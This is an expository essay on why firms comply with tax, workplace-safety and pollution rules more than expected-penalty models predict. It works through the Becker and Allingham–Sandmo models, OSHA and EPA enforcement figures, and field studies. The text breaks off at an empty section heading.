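# Why firms comply with regulation beyond what expected penalties predict

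## What the expected-penalty model predicts

Economists usually use deterrence to explain why firms comply with rules on tax, pollution, workplace safety and similar matters. On their standard account, a firm obeys a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the firm, multiplied by the size of the penalty. Regulators can visit only a few firms in any year and many fines are small, so the account predicts many violations, but researchers have often found fewer than they expected. Compliance beyond what expected penalties predict is called excess compliance, and economists, sociologists and lawyers disagree about what produces it.

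### Becker's model of crime

The model comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, who wanted to know how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. To explain how offenders respond, he used the ordinary economic theory of choice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the article, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, so it also applies to firms.

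Suppose an offence brings in Y, and the punishment, put in money terms, is f. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and with probability 1 − p keeps all of Y. Expected utility is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each amount of money. Raising either p or f lowers the total. Which of them lowers it more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10% rise in p deters someone who likes risk more than a 10% rise in f does, and for someone who dislikes risk it is the other way round. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, responds equally to both. In that case U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf.

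For a firm, write g for the gain from breaking the rule (usually the cost of complying that it saves) and F for the penalty. A risk-neutral firm complies when

g ≤ p × F.

The chance of punishment and the size of the fine matter only through their product. Inspections cost the state money, whereas a fine only transfers it. If offenders are risk-neutral, the state can therefore halve the chance of punishment, double the fine and get the same compliance for less. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. So a low inspection rate does not by itself mean that the model predicts widespread violations, since the prediction also depends on the fines.

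### The application to tax

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted the model to income tax in 1972. *Tax Compliance and Enforcement* (Slemrod 2018) sets out a simple version. A taxpayer decides how much income to hide. If she is not audited, she keeps the tax on it. If she is audited, she pays that tax plus a penalty equal to a fraction f of it. For each dollar of tax evaded, she gains a dollar with probability 1 − p and loses f dollars with probability p, so evasion is profitable on average whenever p(1 + f) < 1. This is the same as the firm's condition, with g equal to one dollar and F equal to the repaid dollar plus the penalty. If the penalty were half the unpaid tax, evasion would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection were at least two-thirds.

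How much she hides depends on her nerves. With a fixed p, a risk-averse taxpayer goes on hiding income until

U′(no audit) / U′(audit) = fp / (1 − p),

where U′ is the value to her of one more dollar in each event. The more she hides, the poorer an audit would leave her and the more she would then value an extra dollar, so the ratio on the left falls until it meets the number on the right.

In this model, as Slemrod notes, the taxpayer treats a legal penalty like any other uncertain cost, so the illegality of evasion has no separate effect on her decision. She stops short of hiding everything because she dislikes risk, and also because larger evasions are easier to detect. A large public company has less reason to avoid risk, because its shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Slemrod suggests that such a company should arguably behave as if risk-neutral, and that something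 else must then explain why it passes up evasion with a positive expected value. One possible explanation he mentions is that customers may prefer to deal with civic-minded firms.

The tax case also shows how easy it is to pick the wrong p. In most countries employers report wages to the tax authority, so the chance of detecting hidden wages is close to one, while the chance of detecting hidden self-employment income is generally much lower. The model can therefore explain honest wage reporting even where auditors examine very few returns. Taxpayers act on the p they perceive, which may differ from the actual probability.

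### A worked example from workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the US. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts conducted 75,000 inspections in 2016, for 8 million workplaces. If inspectors had chosen workplaces at random and never visited one twice, each workplace would have had about a 0.94% chance of being inspected that year. If every inspection had led to a $40,000 penalty, the expected penalty would have been about $375 per workplace that year. A $40,000 penalty is on the high side; it was the level at which most of OSHA's regional offices issued a press release about the offender.

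By this arithmetic, an employer who could save $10,000 a year by leaving machines unguarded should leave them unguarded. The fine would have to exceed $1 million to change that. Over ten years, the risk of discovery rises to 9%, but the employer saves $100,000 against an expected penalty of about $3,600. Johnson describes a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, where an OSHA inspector issued $73,275 in penalties in 2009 for faults that included missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. At the 2016 inspection rate, even that sum amounts to an expected penalty of $690 a year.

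More recent figures make the expected penalty smaller. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 30,283 federal and 38,335 state inspections for fiscal year 2025, or 68,618 in all. Barab (2026) cites the Labor Department inspector general's count of 11.6 million worksites. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports figures from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, that put the average penalty for a serious violation in fiscal 2025 at $4,678 in federal cases and $2,720 in state cases.

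| | Inspections | Workplaces | Yearly chance | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, illustrative penalty | 75,000 | 8 million | 0.94% | $40,000 | $375 |
| Fiscal 2025, same penalty | 68,618 | 11.6 million | 0.59% | $40,000 | $237 |
| Fiscal 2025, average federal penalty for a serious violation | 68,618 | 11.6 million | 0.59% | $4,678 | $28 |

Part of the fall from $375 to $237 may come from different ways of counting workplaces; dividing the 2025 inspections by 8 million workplaces would give a 0.86% chance of inspection. The $28 is for a single violation, and an inspector may cite several. Still, these sums are very small compared with the cost of guarding a machine. They may shrink further, since OSHA plans only 20,855 federal inspections in fiscal 2026 and 22,040 in 2027, along with lower total penalties. If employers complied only because of expected penalties,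 compliance should fall.

The chance of inspection varies widely between firms, but the sums treat it as uniform. OSHA classes 16,311 of its federal inspections in fiscal 2025, more than half, as unprogrammed, meaning that an event such as an injury or a referral prompted them. Complaints prompted 6,664 of these. About half of all federal inspections took place in construction. A roofing contractor with angry employees faces a far higher p than a quiet office does, and if the contractor knows this, its compliance will look puzzling only to someone who uses the national average. However, inspectors miss some violations, so the chance of punishment is lower than the chance of a visit. Even a near-certain visit may not lead to a large fine. EHS Today gives the median federal penalty after a worker's death as $16,550.

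### The extended condition

A fuller condition makes room for the explanations that researchers have offered for excess compliance:

g ≤ p × (F + R) + m.

R is the reputational penalty: what a firm loses when investors, customers, workers or partners learn of a violation, apart from fines, damages and clean-up costs. The last term, m, is what the decision-makers would give up to avoid breaking the rule even if nobody found out. Using one p for both F and R is a simplification, because a journalist may expose a firm that no inspector has visited, and the firm then bears R without F.

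Because m is outside the bracket, rare inspections do not shrink it. A manager who hates breaking the law feels that way whether or not an inspector comes. For the employer who would save $10,000 a year, with p at 0.94% and F at $40,000, publicity closes the gap only if R is more than about $1 million, while an m of $9,625 closes it without any publicity.

Most explanations still assume that the firm weighs its gains against expected losses, and they correct only the inputs. Managers may overestimate p. Johnson points out that many may know little about OSHA's enforcement, because it inspects so few workplaces, and that news of a fine elsewhere can change what they believe. F may be larger than the average fine once lawsuits or closer scrutiny afterwards are included. A firm that fears for its reputation is also calculating, with R as the input. So, for the most part, is a firm that gives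 way to a local community that can hold up a permit, since delay costs money. Competition raises g, because skipping a slow precaution is worth more in a race, such as the one among AI developers.

Felt duty, the sense that one ought to obey a rule whatever the consequences of breaking it, belongs in m. So does legitimacy, the belief that a rule or authority is entitled to obedience. Employees and compliance staff (the people a firm pays to check its own obedience to the law) can affect both p and m. An engineer raises p by reporting a hazard to the regulator and m by persuading a manager that a shortcut is wrong. How far employees can raise p depends on whether they can safely speak up. OSHA docketed 3,352 whistleblower complaints in fiscal 2025, and the agency warns that a large backlog of such cases could deter workers from pointing out hazards.

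Becker's model already allowed for something like m. Besides p and f, his equation for the number of offences includes a catch-all variable, u, which covers a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act", and he acknowledged that education might make people more law-abiding. The tax model needs such a term more because it has trouble explaining why some people evade nothing. It predicts that even a risk-averse taxpayer will hide a little income when the expected gain from evasion is positive. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory that starts from Allingham and Sandmo, discusses changing the model's assumptions about taxpayers' preferences to address the decision whether to evade at all.

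If a researcher calculates p × F, finds that firms comply anyway and attributes the remainder to m, no observation could count against the theory. The remainder could also come from an R that nobody measured, or from managers overestimating p. Researchers need separate evidence to distinguish m from these alternatives, such as survey answers that correlate with later conduct, or firms that follow a rule where nobody could catch them breaking it.

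### Why a firm is not one mind

The conditions above treat the firm as one person who gains g, pays F and feels m. That is nearly true of a business run by its only owner, and Slemrod thinks the deterrence model applies naturally to individuals and small businesses. In a large company, the shareholders pay the fine, while the plant manager who skipped the guardrail may have met a budget target and earned a bonus. Prosecution would punish the manager personally, but the AFL-CIO counts only 144 criminal prosecutions over worker deaths under the US workplace safety act since 1970. The manager may also have changed jobs before any inspector arrives. The worker bears the injury and gets little of the saving. The owners bear some of the cost of injuries if, as Johnson suggests, workers who learn of the danger quit or ask for higher wages.

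This mismatch can favour compliance. A manager who would lose a career in a scandal has more at stake than a shareholder with a hundred other holdings, and may comply when the owners would prefer to risk a violation. A manager who forgoes $9,625 of profit to stay within the law is also mostly giving up the shareholders' money, so a fairly weak sense of duty could produce a large m, at least until superiors question the plant's high costs.

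### What counts as compliance

Excess compliance is easy to confuse with over-compliance, which means doing better than the legal limit requires. Suppose a plant has a permit to discharge 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day. If it discharges exactly 100 even though the expected penalty for discharging 200 is trivial, that is excess compliance but not over-compliance. If it discharges 60, that is over-compliance, but the owners may only be weighing costs. Equipment that just meets the limit on an average day will exceed it on a bad one, so a margin may be worth the money.

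Paper compliance is having the policies and documents a rule requires without following them in practice. A factory may have a written procedure for cutting the power before anyone reaches into a machine, while its workers clear jams with the power on. A researcher who counts manuals and training certificates will record that factory as compliant, and will overstate how far compliance exceeds what expected penalties predict.

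Recorded violations can also mislead, because a citation does not show whether anyone at the firm had weighed g against the expected penalty or knew that the rule existed. The United States has hundreds of workplace safety and health standards, and Johnson observes that even the most well-intentioned firm may not meet them all.

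## How much firms comply, and how far that exceeds the prediction

To measure excess compliance, researchers need to know how many firms obey a rule and how many would obey it if they cared only about expected penalties. Inspection records and firms' own reports give a rough estimate of the first number. The second depends on what compliance costs each firm, and reliable figures on those costs are rare. Some firms would also do what the rule requires without the rule, because it suits them, so their compliance needs no special explanation. Most claims about the excess rest on the looser observation that many firms comply even though regulators seldom inspect and fines are small.

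### The Harrington paradox

The comparison is best known from environmental regulation. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington, quoted in Nyborg and Telle's *A dissolving paradox* (2004), wrote that American regulators inspect most sources of pollution infrequently and, in most states, rarely impose fines or other penalties even for the violations they discover. He added that the sources are nonetheless "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". Heyes and Rickman called this the Harrington paradox in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), and noted that even a violator whom the US Environmental Protection Agency does pursue expects a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying.

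Harrington's paper was mainly theoretical. It showed how a regulator that cannot impose large fines can get more compliance by watching recent violators more closely. He took his evidence on actual compliance from studies of American enforcement in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Nyborg and Telle traced the citations and found little other evidence. Harrington's main source, a 1986 study by Russell and colleagues, contains evidence of widespread violations. Some later theorists cited a 1992 survey that has no compliance data of its own and refers back to Harrington. Canadian figures provide some independent evidence of high compliance: in six of nine industrial sectors, firms met all their monthly pollution standards more than 70% of the time between 1986 and 1989. But studies of lax enforcement in the US and Britain often found violation rates far above 50%.

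Environmental inspections and sanctions were still rare in the United States around 2000. *Regulatory Traffic Jams* (Ruhl, Salzman and Song 2002) reports that in a good year the EPA conducted about 22,000 inspections and the states 146,000, for roughly eight million regulated parties. The average party had about a 2% chance of being inspected each year and a 0.16% chance of being sanctioned. At those odds, a firm that saves $100,000 a year by switching off its pollution controls would profit from leaving them off unless the average sanction exceeded about $60 million.

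Many firms complied. Ruhl and colleagues cite a 1990 study of the paper industry that estimated 75% compliance with limits on water pollution. They also cite the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found 18–27% of major facilities in "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act between 1992 and 1994. That leaves 73–82% without violations that serious. Ruhl and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that violation is normal, but an expected penalty of 0.16% multiplied by a typical fine would predict more violations than this.

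### Safety: Weil's two studies

Johnson's calculation in the previous section put the expected penalty for an unsafe American workplace at a few hundred dollars a year. In *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?*, the economist David Weil (1996) examined how far custom woodworking establishments complied with machine-guarding standards. He concluded that OSHA had large effects on employers' behavior, despite its low profile and limited resources.

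Weil's answer to the question in his title is largely enforcement, though researchers often cite the title as evidence that firms comply for other reasons. If a few inspectors spread across many workplaces change conduct a great deal, then employers either overestimate the chance of a visit or expect one to cost them more than the average fine. Predictions based on national averages underestimate compliance here, but we can infer little from that alone about m, the firm's own reluctance to break the rule.

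Weil's later study, *Assessing OSHA Performance*, found nearly the reverse in construction between 1987 and 1993. Firms in the sample faced a high probability of inspection every year, yet inspections had only a modest effect on their compliance. If fines were similar in the two industries, the simple model would predict more compliance where inspectors came more often. One possible reason for the difference is that a guard bolted to a saw stays there after the inspector leaves, whereas a building site changes from week to week and the firm has to make it safe again each time.

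### Tax, and a tax without enforcement

James Andreoni, Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein concluded in a 1998 survey of the research that the standard model also predicts far more tax evasion than occurs. If the authority audits 1% of returns and the penalty is half the unpaid tax, for example, each dollar evaded costs an average of 1.5 cents in repaid tax and penalty, so a risk-neutral taxpayer should declare nothing. In practice, people may underreport what they owe by close to 20%, according to *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012), which cites the 1998 survey among other work.

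Much of this gap comes from treating the audit rate as the probability of detection, which ignores what employers and banks report to the authorities. Surveys also suggest that people overestimate both the chance of an audit and the fines. Measuring how many people pay for other reasons would require a tax that nobody enforces.

*Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studies a local tax that the Protestant church levies on its members in a large metropolitan area of Bavaria. Members owe the tax by law, and it ranges from €5 to €100 a year depending on income. Each May the church sends them a notice asking them to work out what they owe and transfer it by September. The church has the right to check payments against income tax records, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so. Payments were also private, so members who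 paid nothing were unlikely to be fined or to lose reputation. Anyone who knew this and still paid must have had other motives to comply (m) worth at least as much to them as the tax.

Dwenger and colleagues obtained the income tax records and compared what members owed with what they paid. Their 2014 draft reported that about 20% paid at least the full amount. The other 80% paid too little, and most of them paid nothing.

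Some of the 20% might have wrongly believed the church was checking. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned almost 40,000 people to a control group or to one of 12 altered versions of the notice. Telling people that the chance of an audit was zero changed the compliance rate only slightly, so few had been paying because of that belief. Audit threats strongly affected people who had been evading but had no significant effect on those who already paid in full. Letters that appealed to morality or described what other members did generally had weak effects.

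Many people paid exactly what they owed, although the church welcomes larger sums as donations. Dwenger and colleagues attribute these exact payments to a sense of duty to obey the law, because someone motivated by guilt or generosity would have no particular reason to stop at the legal amount.

This is the cleanest measurement of excess compliance in the three fields. Expected penalties predicted that nobody would comply, but 20% of people did. However, they were individuals, not firms, and they were deciding whether to pay about €100 at most of their own money to a church they could have left, as about 1% did each year. Their behaviour shows that m can exceed zero without enforcement, but it tells us little about whether a plant manager's m could cover the cost of a $100,000 filter.

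### The paradox in Norwegian data

Nyborg and Telle looked for the Harrington paradox in Norway's pollution records and at first seemed to find it. Between 1992 and 2000, firms that had to report their own emissions each year received an inspection every 27 months on average. Only a very small share of detected violations led to criminal penalties. Yet inspectors rarely found persistent, severe violations.

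The paradox largely disappeared once the two economists looked at which penalties each violation carried. Firms often committed minor violations, and the pollution authority usually responded with a letter setting a deadline for fixing the problem. A firm that met the deadline normally faced no further action. Serious violations were uncommon, and firms that committed them faced credible threats of harsh punishment. The authority could impose fines, withdraw a firm's operating permit, or ask the police to prosecute, and the maximum sentence was 15 years in prison. Firms therefore mostly limited their violations to rules with light penalties, as Becker's model predicts.

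The average inspection rate was also misleading, because inspectors visited the plants that could do the most harm every 15 months and those that could do the least every 70 months, and they returned sooner to firms they suspected. They could spend several days on a site, interviewing any employee and going through the books. Many of the permit conditions concerned equipment, maintenance and internal checks, and a firm would find it very hard to hide years of neglect from a visit like that. Nyborg and Telle point out, though, that a visit every two years is useless for catching someone who pours waste into a river for five minutes a month. Firms also had to pay up to about €25,000 for each inspection, even if they had done nothing wrong.

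In the published version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), Nyborg and Telle concluded that high compliance is "a hypothesis rather than an established fact". They accepted that their finding might apply only to Norway. The Norwegian pattern also does not rule out a sense of duty. Managers probably feel worse about poisoning a river than about an incomplete logbook, so m may be highest for the same violations that carry the heaviest penalties. We therefore cannot separate the effect of duty from the effect of penalties using records of violations.

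### Giles on widespread violation

Cynthia Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, disputes the claim of high compliance more directly. In *Next Generation Compliance*, Giles (2022) writes that the rate of serious noncompliance is 25% or more for most environmental rules. For many rules with large effects on health, 50–70% or more of large facilities are in serious violation. For many other rules, the EPA has no idea what the rate is. These findings contradict senior officials, who often assure the public that almost all companies comply, especially the large ones.

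Giles attributes compliance to the design of the rules. The Acid Rain Program, which limits emissions from coal-fired power plants, has a compliance rate above 99%. New Source Review, which requires modern pollution controls at new and substantially altered plants, applies to the same industry, but Giles counts it among the compliance disasters. If power companies obeyed the law out of general respect for it, their record should not vary this much between rules. Giles also dislikes the moral terms of the debate because, in her experience, violations often result from a series of poor choices or failures to choose, rather than a decision to break the law.

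Her figures weaken the officials' claim more than the idea of excess compliance. If 25% of firms seriously violate a rule, up to 75% do not, which is far more compliance than a 0.16% chance of a sanction would predict. But if the violation rate is 70%, with inspectors paying more attention to large plants than to small ones, there may be little excess compliance to explain.

### Biases in the records

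Most of these rates come either from what firms report about themselves or from what inspectors find, and both kinds of record are unreliable.

Compliance rates based on self-reports are probably too high, because a firm that reports its own violations supplies evidence against itself. Telle tested this in an experiment with the Norwegian environmental agency, which randomly assigned firms to audit themselves or to receive an auditor on site. The firms did not know they were in an experiment. On-site auditors found more violations than firms reported in self-audits, and because the assignment was random, the agency cannot have caused the difference by sending its auditors to worse firms. Public bodies can also have an incentive to underreport when readings from their own monitors determine whether an area meets a standard. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and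 Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors for signs that their operators shut them down strategically, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

Inspection records can overstate or understate violations. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so the share of inspections that uncover a violation overstates how common violations are among all firms. But inspectors also miss whatever happens between visits. In Norway, they normally examined routines and equipment instead of measuring emissions, since a plant's emissions may legally vary over a day or a year. Comparisons over time can also mislead because, as Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* mentions, a regulator may inspect less because firms are complying well. The records would then show Harrington's pattern of few inspections and high compliance,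 but only because high compliance had led to fewer inspections.

The measured compliance rate can depend as much on the unit of measurement as on the source. Ruhl and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis in Massachusetts in which about 10% of inspections revealed violations that merited enforcement action. They also cite EPA data on several heavy industries, where the average facility had at least one "noncompliance event" in 3.8 of eight quarters. A plant that exceeds a limit on one day in a quarter is out of compliance for that quarter by the EPA's measure, though it complied on about 99% of days.

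Both kinds of record also include accidental violations. *Regulatory Traffic Jams* reports that two of its three authors, who had advised companies on environmental law, saw many firms violate rules despite well-funded attempts to comply, because the rules were ambiguous or kept changing. A guide for Californian prosecutors concedes that no moderately complex facility handling hazardous materials can be in full compliance at all times. If some violations are accidents, fewer firms choose to break the rules than the violation rate suggests, and compliance exceeds the prediction by more than it appears to.

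### When nobody is watching

Instead of relying on these records, some economists measure pollution independently and compare times when regulators are watching with times when they are not. If firms comply only because of expected penalties, they should comply less as soon as the chance of detection falls.

Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA saves money by letting many sites measure particles in the air only once every six days, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared satellite readings around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a run of clean air. The gap disappeared when a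 monitor was retired, and sites that measured every day showed no such pattern.

The 1.6% is an average for pollution from all sources, including traffic, over an area about ten kilometres square, so it could hide much larger changes at a few factories. It also does not count violations, because the standard applies to counties and a factory that pollutes more on an unmonitored day may still be within its own permit. Local governments, which face penalties when a county fails the standard, seem to have contributed to the difference. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to cut pollution. But some firms were probably responding too, because large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were especially likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can shift their output.

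During the US government shutdown of 2018–19, the government furloughed about 95% of EPA staff, including nearly all of its pollution inspectors, from 22 December to 25 January. *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) examines what coal-fired power plants did in their absence. A shorter account by the same economists, *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (2025), reports that particulate pollution within three kilometres of 204 plants was 15–20% higher than on the same dates in the previous five years. Pollution fell back when the inspectors returned.

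Plants remove these particles from their exhaust with electrostatic precipitators, which use a lot of electricity. An operator can save money by turning one down, and can quickly turn it up again. Only people had been monitoring the particles, whereas sensors in the smokestacks kept recording sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides throughout the shutdown. Managers at the same plants let particle emissions rise but kept emissions of those gases steady. The economists found that weather, electricity demand, the choice of boilers and the type of coal did not explain the rise in particles.

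This is strong evidence against a large m for that rule, but it has limits. The increase is an average, so it could come from a few plants switching their precipitators off or from most plants turning them down slightly. Some plants may have been well below their legal limits and emitted more while staying within them. Plants also still faced some chance of detection, since the furlough applied to federal inspectors and the states carry out most inspections.

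A longer lapse began on 26 March 2020, when the EPA suspended monitoring requirements for companies that claimed the pandemic had affected them (*More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a group that tracks US environmental data). *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that pollution then rose by 11.8% in counties with more sites on the federal register of toxic releases, relative to counties with fewer. This agrees with the shutdown study but is harder to interpret, because the pandemic also changed factory output and driving.

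Staff cuts at the EPA are now providing another test. The agency lost more than a fifth of its enforcement staff between 2007 and 2018, while inspections fell by a third, and it has made significant staff cuts again since January 2025. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes a broad retreat from protecting air and water. If firms respond as the coal plants did, pollution should rise, but official violation counts may well fall because fewer inspectors will find fewer violations. Researchers will need satellites and smokestack sensors to see what firms are doing.

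### The size of the excess

No single percentage describes the excess for firms in general, but the American water figures suggest a maximum. Of the major facilities, 73–82% avoided significant violations. The excess must be smaller than that, because inspectors visit these facilities more often than the average regulated party, which gives some of them a reason to comply, and because some plants would have met the limits for their own convenience. For the church tax, the excess was 20% without any enforcement, but that figure covers only individuals and small sums.

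The kind of rule probably matters more than the field. Power plants comply almost completely with limits on gases that sensors measure continuously, and the model explains this because p is close to one. Rules that make firms install lasting equipment, such as a machine guard or a filter, are also fairly easy to enforce with rare visits. Nyborg and Telle add that equipment often makes it cheaper to stay within the limits later, so a firm that has already paid for it gains less from violating them. Compliance with such rules can look excessive compared with the average fine even when much of it is a response to enforcement. The case that firms comply more than the model predicts is weakest where compliance costs money every day and a lapse leaves no trace, as with the precipitators.

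Firms probably still comply more than expected penalties predict, though the later evidence supports a much smaller gap than Harrington's three statements suggest. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, reviewed research on pollution, safety and tax and concluded that inspections and penalties deter a good deal but cannot explain all of firms' environmental behaviour. Part of the remaining gap may come from penalties that firms fear but researchers have not counted.

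## How enforcement deters more than the average fine suggests

A violation often has consequences beyond the fine. The regulator may inspect the firm again sooner and punish the next offence more heavily, so a firm that looks a few years ahead has more to lose than the average fine. Managers may also overestimate the risk of being penalised, or revise their estimate when the regulator fines a neighbouring firm.

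### Harrington's two groups

Many American states cap the fine for an environmental violation, for example at $5,000 a day. Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) shows how a regulator under such a cap can still get firms to comply when compliance costs more than the expected fine.

The regulator sorts firms into a light group, which it seldom inspects and fines little, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines more. If inspectors catch a firm violating in the light group, the firm moves to the strict group. If they find a firm complying in the strict group, it has a chance of moving back, but a firm that violates there stays.

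The numbers below come from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), which tested the model in a laboratory. Complying costs 200 per period in both groups.

| | Light group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the strict group | A complying firm has a 90% chance of moving to the light group |

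A firm that considered only the current period would violate in both groups, because 200 is more than either expected fine. Suppose instead that it looks ahead and counts a cost in the next period as 90% of the same cost today. If it always violates, it never leaves the strict group once there. It then pays an average of 150 per period, which adds up to 150 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,500 in today's terms.

The alternative is to comply in the strict group and violate in the light one. Write S for the total future cost of this policy to a firm now in the strict group, and L for the cost to a firm now in the light group. Then

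S = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45L + 0.55S)

L = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8L + 0.2S).

The 0.45 is the 50% chance of an inspection times the 90% chance of release. Solving the equations gives S ≈ 877 and L ≈ 599. Complying therefore costs the firm in the strict group much less (877) than always violating (1,500), although each period of compliance costs 50 more than the expected fine. The firm would keep complying at any cost per period up to about 352, more than twice the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage.

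Once back in the light group, the firm stops complying. A violation there costs 10 in expected fines, plus a 20% chance of being moved to the strict group, which would raise the firm's future costs by 277. After discounting, the total is about 60, far less than the 200 it costs to comply. All the firm's violations therefore occur while it is in good standing. It spends an average of five periods in the light group and a little over two in the strict one, so it complies only 31% of the time.

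The regulator cannot easily have both strong leverage and high compliance. If it cut the inspection rate in the light group from 20% to 1%, firms in the strict group would comply at costs up to about 705, because after release they could violate for a very long time with little risk of a penalty. But they would then comply only 2% of the time overall. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that sorting firms this way gives no advantage to a regulator that wants full compliance, because a firm that always complies pays the same in both groups and has no reason to fear a transfer. Friesen also found that the regulator could save inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random and never inspecting the light one, provided that firms still had to comply to get out, since the prospect of release is their incentive to comply.

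The firm also has to care about the future. If it counted next period's costs at only 40% of today's, it would violate in the strict group too. A company close to bankruptcy may well think this way.

Cason and Gangadharan gave 114 students these choices, for small sums of money. With the numbers above, students violated 89% of the time in the light group and 37% of the time in the strict one. When the chance of release after a clean inspection was only 10%, violations in the strict group rose to 49%, whereas the model predicts a jump from 0% to 100%. So the prospect of release mattered, but much less than the model predicts. Even when complying cost 375, too much to be worthwhile, students in the strict group with the better chance of release complied 36% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to mistakes, which people make more often when they lose little money by them. Honesty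 does not explain it, since every student violated at least a third of the time. Some excess compliance by firms could also come from mistakes, if managers do not bother to work out whether a small violation would be profitable.

There is some evidence that real regulators behave like the one in Harrington's model. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study by Eric Helland, in which regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after a violation was discovered. They also cite a 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

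Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated a much larger effect in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). The EPA designates some repeat offenders against air pollution rules as high-priority violators and fines them more. The economists fitted a model to plants' decisions about investing in pollution controls and calculated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but kept fines constant. The figure comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts plants' responses.

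### Trading leniency for compliance

A regulator may also tolerate violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others, as in Heyes and Rickman's model of "regulatory dealing".

Suppose a firm has two plants. Complying would cost 60 at the older plant and 140 at the newer one, and the agency can threaten an expected penalty of 50 at each. If the agency handles the plants separately, the firm violates at both. But the agency can offer to ignore the newer plant if the older one complies, and threaten to pursue both if it does not. The firm then complies at the older plant, because spending 60 there avoids a total expected penalty of 100. A researcher looking at that plant alone would see a firm spending 60 to avoid an expected penalty of 50. The records would also show an unpunished violation at the newer plant.

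Such deals work only if both sides expect to meet again. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz similarly uses evolutionary game theory to conclude that self-interested firms cooperate if they care enough about future encounters and the agency is both "vengeful and forgiving". But in these deals the agency gets compliance with one rule by tolerating violations of another, so they cannot explain why an industry would comply with nearly all its rules.

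### What other firms learn from a fine

Economists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it, from general deterrence, its effect on other firms that learn of it. Early studies of pollution looked mainly at the firm that had been inspected or penalised, but Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, also looked at its neighbours.

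The study used monthly records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year, and the mills had to report their own discharges every month, so violations were fairly easy to find. But regulators seldom punished them, issuing 24 fines for 423 violations between 1988 and 1996. The average fine was $48,000, which works out to about $2,700 per violation.

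In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward suggest that managers do not know how tough their regulator is and learn from what it does to others. OSHA's press releases about large fines seem to work similarly.

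The effect faded to about 27% in the second year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Managers may give more weight to recent events. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) offer a theory in which enforcement has start-up costs, such as hiring specialists and researching targets. An agency that has just punished one firm has already paid those costs and can continue at little extra cost, so other firms have reason to be careful for a while.

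Only about 2% of mills violated their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction means the fine prevented violations at little more than one mill in a hundred each month. The estimate also rests on only 24 fines and on the mills' own reports, which Telle's Norwegian experiment gives reason to distrust. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, though they acknowledge that a mill could evade this test by cleaning up for the visit.

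The pattern is less clear for chemical plants. Dietrich Earnhart studied their discharges from 1995 to 2001 in a workshop paper published in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Plants discharged less oxygen-depleting waste when federal courts had penalized more of the other chemical plants in the area, but more when the EPA's administrative courts had done so. Perhaps the EPA issues more administrative penalties where pollution is getting worse, which would hide any deterrent effect.

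### Why fines increase over-compliance

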